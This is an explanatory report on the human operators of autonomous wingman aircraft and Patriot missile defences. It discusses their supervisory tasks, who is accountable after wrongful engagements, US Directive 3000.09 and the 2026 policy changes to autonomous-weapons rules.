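# Human operators of AI-enabled fighter aircraft and missile defences: their tasks, accountability and training

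## The operators, the aircraft and the interceptors

Fighter pilots and missile-defence crews both supervise weapons that can carry out much of an attack without further human help. This is new for pilots. Several air forces are buying autonomous wingmen, uncrewed combat aircraft that take broad orders from a crewed aircraft and work out how to follow them. Missile-defence crews have supervised such weapons since the 1980s, when the US Army fielded Patriot, a ground-based system of radar, computers and launchers. Patriot can launch its interceptors (missiles that destroy an incoming missile, drone or aircraft) without a person giving the final order.

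Operators of AI-enabled fighter aircraft and missile defences remain accountable for the weapons while doing less of the work themselves. Whether that is fair depends on practical details such as how many seconds they had, what the screen showed and which orders they could still cancel. Most of the public evidence on these points is American, and much of the detail about tactics and software is secret.

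### A task for a wingman, a label on a screen

In autumn 2026 the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat American fighter, gave orders in flight to an uncrewed jet. The jet was a YFQ-44A Fury from the defence company Anduril, part of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, under which the US Air Force buys its autonomous wingmen. Stassis, reporting for Military Times, described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who issued high-level directives. The pilot left the steering to the Fury's mission autonomy software, which turns an order into manoeuvres, sensor use and proposed attacks. The software carried out the directives in real time, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

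Airforce Technology reported that the pilot directed one wingman. The Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, the combat tasks or any details of the software, so it is unclear how much the pilot was responsible for. Orders to search a block of sky and to clear it of enemy aircraft are both high-level commands, but a pilot who gives the second is accountable for far more.

A Patriot crew sits in a control station and watches a display where little happens for most of a shift. When the system detects an object, the display shows a track, which is the system's record of that object with its estimated path, type and identity. If the track is labelled "ballistic missile", the crew has very little time to respond. The crew does not control when this happens and cannot look out of a window to check the label.

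During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one such label was wrong. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the case in *Patriot Wars* (2017), a memoir-like paper. He writes that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track and there was no missile. The interceptor launched at the false track switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

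### The people around the operator

Other people decide much of what can happen before the pilot or the crew acts. For the aircraft, the first is the mission planner, who sets out the route, the expected threats and the limits on what each aircraft may do. In the air, the flight lead commands the formation and is responsible for how its pilots work together. Tactics for how a flight lead should divide wingmen among several pilots are still at an early stage. Stassis reported that airmen at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada have been using the Fury to build the basic procedures.

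The battle manager works from a radar aircraft or a ground centre, sees more of the sky than any fighter pilot, and assigns targets. An Australian test in December 2025 divided the work among three aircraft. An uncrewed MQ-28A Ghost Bat, Boeing's Australian-made wingman, fired its first missile at a target drone. According to Defense News' *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (2026), the crew of a two-seat F/A-18F fighter fed the targeting data while the crew of an E-7A radar aircraft provided command and control. Had the shot gone wrong, an investigator would have had to trace any bad information to its source before asking who gave the order.

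Patriot units have a more formal chain of command. Each battery has a radar, a control station and launchers, and a tactical control officer and a small crew work the screens in the control station. A battalion commands several batteries, and its tactical director passes them orders. A named person or post above the battalion holds engagement authority, which is the right to order or permit an attack.

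Army Patriot units operate under Air Force control, and after the F-18 shootdown the Air Force took away their authority to engage, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. The argument for them is that the Air Force knows better than any battery where its own aircraft are. Hawley objects that a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew could ask for permission and get it, so the new rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Both points seem right. Moving the decision up gives it to someone with a better picture, but it takes seconds that the crew may not have.

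Developers and testers are the furthest from the event and are easily overlooked. Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the logic for its automatic mode had come from. The source was Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, in cluttered air where its computers are more likely to mistake one kind of object for another. Hawley thinks the Army never fully understood this difference. The engineers who borrowed that logic in the 1970s therefore influenced what a crew faced in 2003, though no crew member could have questioned them.

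The wingman programmes have a comparable group of people supporting the pilot. The F-22 test alone involved a test wing, a test and evaluation squadron, a software engineering group, an experimental operations unit, the F-22 programme office and a branch for CCA autonomy software. These people decide which situations to put the software through before a pilot has to rely on it.

### Supervisory control, approval and veto

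Engineers and psychologists call this kind of work supervisory control. The operator sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes when needed. Military writers often distinguish between a person "in the loop", who performs a necessary step in each attack, and a person "on the loop", who monitors a process that will go ahead without their input.

Hawley came to doubt that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system, and goes as far as calling it unreasonable to expect them to. Long watches with nothing happening wear down attention. An operator who has been watching passively also tends to lack situation awareness, a grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next, and without it has no good basis for stepping in. Hawley's view is that of one specialist and was formed mostly on one system, although it draws on wider research on automation. It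 may apply less to a pilot who is actively giving a wingman orders than to a crew waiting for a track, but the pilot also has to fly an aircraft.

How much the supervisor's attention matters depends on what the system does when the supervisor does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The people, screens and radar are the same in both. If the operator is distracted, confused or slow, Patriot may let through a real missile heading for a barracks in semi-automatic mode, or shoot down a friendly pilot in automatic mode.

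This is why nobody has banned the veto arrangement. Hawley, who spent years warning against its careless use, accepts that some form of automatic mode is necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive together, because a crew approving each shot could not keep up. After launch, Patriot operators still have a short time in which they can abort an interceptor in flight.

Wingman tests so far give examples of operators approving attacks. In an Australian strike test, the Ghost Bat took off and flew to a good release point by itself, but dropped a guided bomb on a ground target only after a Boeing operator at a ground station had authorised the attack, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026). Boeing presented this as keeping humans "firmly in control". That is a fair description of a test with a designated target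 on a range, but it would be less apt in a fight where the aircraft also proposed the target and the operator had ten seconds and one screen to judge the proposal.

A crew that approves whatever the screen proposes is in effect running an automatic system, even if the system is set to require their approval. American air and missile defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley complains that nobody ever clearly defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, officials considered the requirement met by little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

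### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Everyday English uses these three words almost interchangeably. After a wrongful attack it helps to keep them apart.

Responsibility has two common senses. It can mean a job, such as the tactical director's responsibility for orders to the batteries. It can also mean deserved blame, which most people assign only if the person knew or should have known what was going on and could have acted differently. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to an authority that can impose consequences, such as a commander or a board of inquiry. Liability means that a court may convict someone of a crime, or order a person, a company or a state to pay for the damage.

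The F-18 case shows the difference between a task, accountability, blame and criminal liability. The battalion's tactical director had the task of giving orders to the launchers. An Army board held that officer accountable by examining the officer's conduct and recommending a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley disputed the blame, and thought the reprimand undeserved because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. A reprimand is a form of military discipline and is much less serious than a criminal conviction.

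An engineer who chose unsuitable logic decades earlier may deserve some blame yet never appear before a board. A government may also pay compensation for a death without anyone establishing that a particular person did wrong.

### Fixed rules and machine learning

Talk of "AI-enabled" weapons runs together two kinds of software that put the operator in rather different positions.

With fixed-rule automation, programmers write the conditions themselves. A simplified rule might label an object a ballistic missile if its speed, height and path fall within certain bounds. Even if the rule is bad, an engineer can read it, and an instructor can teach crews when it fails. With machine learning, programmers train a model on examples or in simulated trials until its results are good enough. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and engineers usually cannot tell from the model's numbers why it produced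 a particular output. They learn where the model fails mainly by testing it, and further training can change where it fails.

By Hawley's account, Patriot follows fixed rules. Its engagement logic descends from 1970s software, and Hawley calls it "brittle", meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The account, which runs to 2017, does not support describing Patriot's firing logic as AI in the current sense, so "automated" is the better word. This distinction offers limited reassurance, because readable rules did not prevent the loss of the F-18.

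For the American wingmen the answer is not public, and there may be more than one. In June 2026 the Air Force gave six companies places in a six-year pool for mission autonomy software, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, immediately began work in direct competition, and the Air Force plans to name a main supplier by summer 2027. It can still license software from any of the six while the pool lasts. Government-owned technical standards allow the software to be moved between types of aircraft. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Shield AI's product, Hivemind, has already flown CCAs in formation.

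Buyers have good reasons to like this, since they avoid dependence on one firm, but pilots may see drawbacks as well as benefits. A pilot could spend a year learning how a Fury behaves and then encounter the same airframe running another company's software, perhaps with a different balance of written rules and learned behaviour. American officials and reporters call the same aircraft both "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous", and a pilot cannot tell from either word which functions, if any, come from machine learning.

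### What is in service in December 2026

The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, and Patriot crews first fought ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The American wingmen, by contrast, have so far fired only at simulated targets.

They are, however, in production. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42A Vengeance and to Anduril for the FQ-44A Fury (a Y in front of either designation marks a prototype). It did not disclose the value of the contracts or the number of aircraft. The first Fury came off the assembly line in July, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). The Fury launched a missile in a test in July and the Vengeance did so in November, and both are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The Air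 Force has declined to discuss the test plans or its goals for the exercise.

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink has set out goals of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, at least 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, and about 1,000 eventually. Some coverage gives the goal as 1,000 by 2032. According to MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032*, that figure combines 500 CCAs with 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, a cheaper type that is to succeed the MQ-9 Reaper drone.

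Funding is not yet certain, so the goal for 2032 is best read as an intention. For fiscal 2027 the Air Force asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs, $150 million in advance procurement for the following year and about $1.37 billion for research and development. Congress has not approved the request, and a stopgap budget runs until 11 December. General Atomics is meanwhile building aircraft with its own funds, according to its *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026).

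Australia has eight early Ghost Bats in testing and ten of later versions on order, and expects to have ten operational aircraft by 2028.

Europe is further behind. Centrum.cz's *Německo vybírá bojový doprovod pro stíhačky* described Germany's search for a wingman it could field around 2029, with bids from Airbus with Kratos, Boeing with Rheinmetall, and the German company Helsing. In October 2026 Germany dropped its plan to buy Boeing's Ghost Bat quickly, and Newdick (2026), in *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan*, expects the broader competition to run into the next decade. The joint Franco-German fighter project also collapsed in 2026. According to dpa's *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026), Germany's defence minister wants a decision by the end of March 2027 on whether to replace it with the British-Italian-Japanese fighter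 programme or an Airbus-led project.

In Turkey, the manufacturer Baykar has delivered three Kızılelma uncrewed jets, which entered service on 19 November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service*. Baykar did not say which branch received them, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye becomes 1st to add unmanned fighter jet to military inventory*. Baykar calls the Kızılelma the first uncrewed fighter in service anywhere, which is true only if one does not count China's GJ-11, a stealthy strike drone.

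The Chinese air force revealed in November 2025 that the GJ-11 had entered service, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). Global Times is a state newspaper, and outsiders can do little to check its military reporting. Chinese footage has shown the drone in formation with crewed fighters, and state television describes it as a future "loyal wingman". But according to the same report, operators in a ground cabin control the entire flight, including the aircraft's attitude, which sounds closer to remote piloting than to a fighter pilot giving broad orders. The FH-97A is a likelier candidate for the wingman role. China showed what looks like a full-size FH-97A at the Zhuhai air show, but the aircraft's air force markings do not prove that it has entered service, as UA.News' *China shows apparently full-sized FH-97A drone in Zhuhai*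 points out.

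## Setting the limits of delegation before a mission

Other people decide most of what an AI-enabled wingman may do before the pilot gives it a first order, and most of what a missile-defence system may do before its crew starts a shift. Lawyers review the weapon, engineers test it, officials approve it, and commanders set out what it may attack, where, for how long and on whose authority. The operator can usually tighten these limits but can loosen very few of them.

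For American forces, the main public rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The directive sets conditions for weapons that fire without human approval but does not ban them. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the text, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

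The directive's central condition is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the circumstances.

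The wording is looser than it may look, because it covers commanders as well as operators, and the use of force in general rather than each shot. A commander who puts a battery in automatic mode for an hour, with good reason to expect only missiles to come that way, might satisfy it even if the crew never decides on any individual target. That seems defensible as a design rule. But if the arrangement is acceptable because of the commander's judgement, any examination of a failure should start with that judgement.

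### Legal review, testing and senior approval

Before a service buys or modifies a weapon, it must have lawyers review whether the weapon complies with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. The lawyers judge the weapon in its intended use, so they can find a missile lawful without deciding whether any particular shot would be lawful.

The legal review leaves a written record. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, adds legal reviews to the reports Congress receives on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. An operator cannot reopen the review from a cockpit or control station, and may never have read it. If the lawyers assumed that a wingman would fight only over open sea, somebody has to tell the pilot before the aircraft crosses a coast.

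The lawyers now have less time for counter-drone weapons. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo under which they should finish their work within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, which makes refusing more work. The memo did not change the rules on operational use.

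Testing starts before a weapon enters service and should continue afterwards. The services run the tests, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges the results for the programmes that office oversees. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for unexpected behaviour. Software changes made after the first round of operational tests also need testing, to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. Such retesting is important for wingmen whose mission autonomy software the Air Force can replace with another company's.

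Testing cannot eliminate the risk, and the directive does not require it to. Under its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An unintended engagement is an attack on something that commanders and operators did not mean to attack, including a friendly aircraft. Someone therefore accepts some chance of friendly fire before the weapon is fielded, as with any useful weapon. That person will not be the operator when friendly fire happens, and the test reports are the best evidence of what they knew when they accepted the risk.

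Operators rely on monitoring after fielding to learn about new faults, but it is uncertain how well programmes do this. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of 10 officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their projects in an operational environment. The sample is tiny, the projects ranged from weapons to surveillance tools, and some were at an early stage, so the figures should not be read as findings about wingmen or Patriot.

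Some weapons also need senior approval, both before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Before approving fielding, the three must verify, among other things, that the controls and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgement, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

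The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Since the fiscal 2026 act, the Secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. An investigator would therefore have a dated record to request, though the weapon's crew might never be told of the waiver.

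### Classifying a wingman and a battery

Whether a weapon needs the senior review depends mainly on which of three definitions it meets. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous system is an autonomous system whose operators can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

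The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* noted. The following is therefore an interpretation of the directive's text, not an official ruling.

If a wingman finds three aircraft, identifies them as hostile, recommends attacking the nearest and waits for the pilot's approval, it is semi-autonomous. The directive expressly allows software in this category to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected and time the shot, as long as a person keeps control over which targets to attack. It sets no minimum time for the pilot to consider a proposal, so a pilot who taps "approve" after two seconds has still selected the target for the purposes of classification, whether or not the choice was a good one.

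A semi-autonomous wingman is exempt from the senior review only if the Air Force does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Adding a mode that lets it choose its own targets would bring the whole aircraft under review, even if pilots rarely used that mode. The exemption depends on how the Air Force intends the aircraft to work, not on what it is technically able to do. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, although operators have run them with a human making the final decision. A wingman could likewise contain nearly all the software it needs to attack alone and still count as semi-autonomous. The military would then be relying on a procedure or a software setting to stop it from attacking alone.

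The pilot's order also affects whether the wingman counts as an autonomous weapon. A "specific target group" can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, so a pilot could select four jets and let the wingman decide which to attack first. A general class of target, or a model of aircraft, does not qualify. An order to destroy any enemy fighter in a block of sky would therefore make the wingman an autonomous weapon, and it would need the senior review because its purpose is to attack rather than to defend a base or vehicle. Two orders that sound much alike over the radio can put the wingman in different categories. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region, must ensure that nobody uses a system outside its approved category.

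A Patriot battery in automatic mode is easier to classify. It selects and engages targets without further input, and the crew can intervene, so it is an operator-supervised autonomous system. Such systems are exempt from the senior review if they target "materiel" (equipment rather than people) and defend occupied installations or crewed platforms against attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle one at a time. A battery protecting an air base from ballistic missiles fits this exemption almost exactly. In any case, the Army had fielded Patriot 28 years before the directive first appeared in 2012.

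The exemption is less clear in two cases. It covers "static" defence of installations, which does not obviously include a battery protecting troops on the move, unless their vehicles count as crewed platforms. It is also unclear whether a crewed aircraft counts as "materiel", since it is equipment with a person inside. The directive refers readers to a separate military dictionary for that term and does not discuss this case, which is unfortunate because the best-known Patriot errors involved crewed aircraft.

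If these readings are right, the American requirement for high-level review of autonomous weapons will usually not cover the weapons used by the pilot and the battery crew, the two kinds of operator most likely to face a friendly-fire inquiry. The pilot's wingman is exempt because a person picks each target, and the battery is exempt because its crew has no time to do so. There are good reasons for both exemptions. Three senior officials cannot review every guided missile, and even Hawley accepts that missile defences need an automatic mode for large attacks. Legal review, testing and operator training still apply, and procurement officials should record why the exemption fits, before development and again before fielding.

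### Rules of engagement and engagement authority

Once a type of weapon has been approved, rules of engagement determine what its operator may do with it at a given time. These orders state when and against whom forces may attack, and whose permission they need. Senior commanders issue them, lower-level commanders can add restrictions, and the details are usually secret.

Air-defence commanders also delegate with a short order called the weapons control status. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment answers a coded electronic query to show that an aircraft is friendly. If it fails on an aircraft returning to base and nothing else marks the aircraft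 as friendly, a crew under weapons free may shoot it down without breaking the order. A crew under weapons tight would first have to misidentify it as hostile. By choosing the status, the commander decides whether friendly pilots or the forces being defended bear more of the risk when an aircraft cannot be identified.

Automation makes this kind of delegation harder to see. A rule that permits an attack on aircraft showing hostile intent requires a judgement about intent, whereas a battery in automatic mode uses radar measurements. Whoever authorises that mode has decided in advance that the measurements are a good enough substitute for that judgement. The logs should record who changed the rules or the status, and when. The operator can often hold fire when the rules allow an attack, but cannot lawfully attack when they forbid it. The operator also has little chance of changing the software's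 criteria during a shift.

The commander and the mission planner both help set the limits on area and time. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request more input from the operator. So a wingman that chases a target to the edge of its assigned block should turn back or call the pilot. Calling requires a working link, which an enemy will try to jam, so planners have to decide before the mission what the aircraft does if it gets no answer.

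Even a well-drawn limit can become outdated during a mission. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Aircraft scatter much faster than tanks, so a wingman could face the same problem within a minute or so of the pilot's order. A short time limit would help, but it would also mean more requests to a busy pilot.

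Engagement authority is the last limit in this sequence and the one most closely tied to individuals. Commanders can hold it at a high level or pass it down, as the dispute over Patriot after 2003 showed, and the directive leaves that choice to them. The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. It contains no formula for dividing fault among a general who approved automatic mode, a tactical director who passed on an order and a crew member who did not press a button. Courts and boards must determine liability for a breach separately.

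Britain puts more weight than the United States on naming a responsible officer early. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how they develop and use AI. The American directive mostly gives duties to existing posts, and it leaves approval of weapons that do not go through the senior review to ordinary procurement rules. A British investigator would therefore have a named officer to start with, but that officer oversees all of an organisation's AI work. In both countries, the investigator would need the operational orders to establish who held engagement authority on a given night.

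### The 2026 changes

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which covers how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the unclassified document, but Bloomberg reporters gained access to it, and NDTV carried their account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

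This is roughly the difference between Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes, extended to targeting in general. The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. The same document contains warnings against over-reliance on AI output. Under it, commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. A commander would therefore have the same responsibility but a smaller part in each decision.

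President Trump followed on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about speeding up military and intelligence adoption of AI. It gave Hegseth 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of it after that. It also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues within the same 90 days.

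One provision that could directly help operators requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Air Force enforces this, a contractor should not be able to alter an AI wingman's behaviour between flights without telling anyone. The Air Force would still decide whether to tell the pilot about a change.

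The memorandum gives less guidance on accountability for attacks. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, correctly describes it as placing accountability for AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But the passage on accountability makes commanders "at every level of command" answer for meeting obligations on censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The passage does not mention wrongful engagements or divide responsibility for them.

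The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon had not published a revised directive by 5 December. It may be late, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it, as happened with the targeting doctrine. Until a revision is published, outsiders can check officials' conduct only against the 2023 directive.

Official statements do not always match that version. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive defines weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention and sets out how to get them approved. The official also said that responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. Few people would disagree, but this is much less reassuring to an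 operator who has been told that a human is always in the loop and then finds that their only control is an override button.

### The argument over speed

Within a week, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the 90-day deadline. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that weaker safeguards or hurried reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting allied forces or local civilians so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in their territory, and requested answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he had not received a reply.

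The Pentagon argues that moving slowly also kills people. In a January strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate when they delay fielding. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, cited Ukraine as a warning, saying drone warfare there had caught the United States "flat-footed", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. He also insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level".

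This argument is strong for a base already under drone attack, where a six-month wait for paperwork leaves people undefended. It is weaker for a wingman, because the Air Force is still working out basic procedures for its CCAs and does not expect a large combat-ready fleet for years, which leaves time for testing. Cutting the tests short would leave the pilot to find out where a machine-learning model fails.

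Horowitz, now outside government, is less worried than Gallego about the rewrite and trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. It surely does, but the Army also wanted a reliable Patriot and, by Hawley's account, still did not fully understand the logic it had inherited.

Hegseth's January memo also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is a department policy, so the board may be able to waive parts of it, although the memo does not mention the directive. Because the duty to notify Congress applies to waivers "under" the directive, the Pentagon might argue that it had nothing to report if the board used its own power to drop a test. This is not known to have happened.

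Congress could close this gap by putting the rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the existing review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

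The record of target selection may be the most useful part of the bill for accountability. After a wrongful attack, an investigator could compare the data the software used with what the operator saw, and would rely less on the crew's memory. The bill also sets criteria for testing. It would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that the systems work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

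The House committee's version is shorter and defers more to the Pentagon. By mid-November the two chambers had not agreed on a final defence act, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and the Democrats were about to take control of both.

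## Directing an autonomous wingman and authorising its weapons

Once the limits are set, the pilot can start giving orders. No air force has published a complete record of an order being given and carried out, but flight tests and officials' remarks are enough to reconstruct a likely sequence. Suppose an F-22 pilot wants a wingman to patrol a block of sky ahead of the formation and attack any enemy aircraft the pilot approves as a target.

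### From the tablet to the manoeuvre

The wingman already has a plan when it joins the crewed fighter, and the pilot may have had no part in writing it. In Anduril's tests, Air Force operators on the ground uploaded a mission plan, started the automatic taxi and take-off, and gave the aircraft tasks in flight, according to Janes.

The pilot first decides which task to assign. To send commands, the pilot uses a tablet connected by data link to the mission autonomy software, as Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen described in the Air & Space Forces Association panel discussion *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). Jensen commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs).

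In a February 2026 test, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for a CCA. The pilot could order tactical manoeuvres, move waypoints (the points on the drone's route), set up combat patrols and assign "threat engagement tasks", according to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22 for Mock Combat* (2026). Moving a waypoint is close to steering, while setting up a combat patrol leaves far more to the software. The term "threat engagement" is too vague to show how much the software would decide. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs fighter and CCA purchasing, told the same panel as Jensen that experienced users prefer to give broad orders, which he compared to "plays".

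The software then has to carry out an order such as "patrol". Helfrich divided this software into flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy, which supplies the tactics that a human pilot would otherwise provide. The Air Force wants one common interface for every company's mission autonomy software, so that it can change the software without changing the tablet. In February 2026 a Fury flew under Shield AI's software and then switched to a second package without landing. Jensen hopes that companies will eventually be able to take a behaviour that pilots dislike and fix it overnight.

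An investigator could reasonably ask a pilot why they ordered a patrol. But because the software changes so often, the people who wrote and tested that week's version are better placed to explain why the aircraft turned left halfway through.

The wingman then reports back to the pilot. Jensen said that feedback goes both ways over the link, so the pilot can check whether the aircraft is doing what they commanded. In a 2026 test with an F-35 pilot, the drone sent back its responses to commands along with its location, altitude and velocity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. A pilot can use those data to see where the wingman is, but not to learn why it is there or what it will do next.

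With older automation, crews could treat a surprise as a malfunction. A test pilot argues in War on the Rocks that autonomous software can also do something correct that nobody expected, so the supervisor has to work out whether a surprise is a malfunction or correct behaviour. On one early flight, the software had only to hold an altitude and a speed and stay inside a boundary. The aircraft made a wrong turn, and the pilot sent it to a planned heading to avoid a possible mid-air collision, according to the summary in Avi-Go's *US Air Force Urged to Develop Agent-Specific Manuals for Commanding Autonomous Collaborative*.

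That decision was fairly easy because the task was so simple that the turn was plainly wrong. A wingman that leaves its patrol line to avoid an enemy radar might look much the same as one making a mistaken turn on a display of position, altitude and speed. The pilot would have little basis for deciding whether to intervene, and could override a good decision or allow a bad one to continue.

### From a proposed target to a launch

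The fullest public description of an attack comes from the Fury's July 2026 missile test. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force* (2026), Anduril vice-president Mark Shushnar said the aircraft took off, the company's Lattice software detected the target, an operator ordered the engagement and the aircraft fired. The software also locked on and calculated the intercept course. After the fire order, it took over again to release the missile, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*.

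In the attack itself, the operator therefore decided only whether to fire at a target that the software had found. The target in that test existed only as data, so its identity was not in doubt. A pilot in combat would need to know where the identification came from. It might rest on the wingman's sensors alone, or the fighter's own radar and a radar aircraft might support it, with or without an IFF reply. The Air Force has not published an approval screen, so it is unclear whether the pilot would see any of this evidence or only a label reading "hostile".

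CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons", and only a human operator may decide to release them, according to DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), a military press release. This is a policy of the CCA programme, which the Air Force could change. Directive 3000.09 does not require it, although New Atlas and La Nouvelle Tribune both attribute it to American rules that forbid autonomous release.

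There is almost no public information about the last step, checking the result. Some versions of the AIM-120, the missile used in the American tests, can hit targets more than 100 kilometres away, so the pilot will often have to rely on sensors to tell whether the missile worked. If the track disappears, the missile has probably hit something, but the pilot still does not know what. The Air Force has not disclosed whether a pilot could abort a wingman's missile in flight, as a Patriot crew briefly can with an interceptor.

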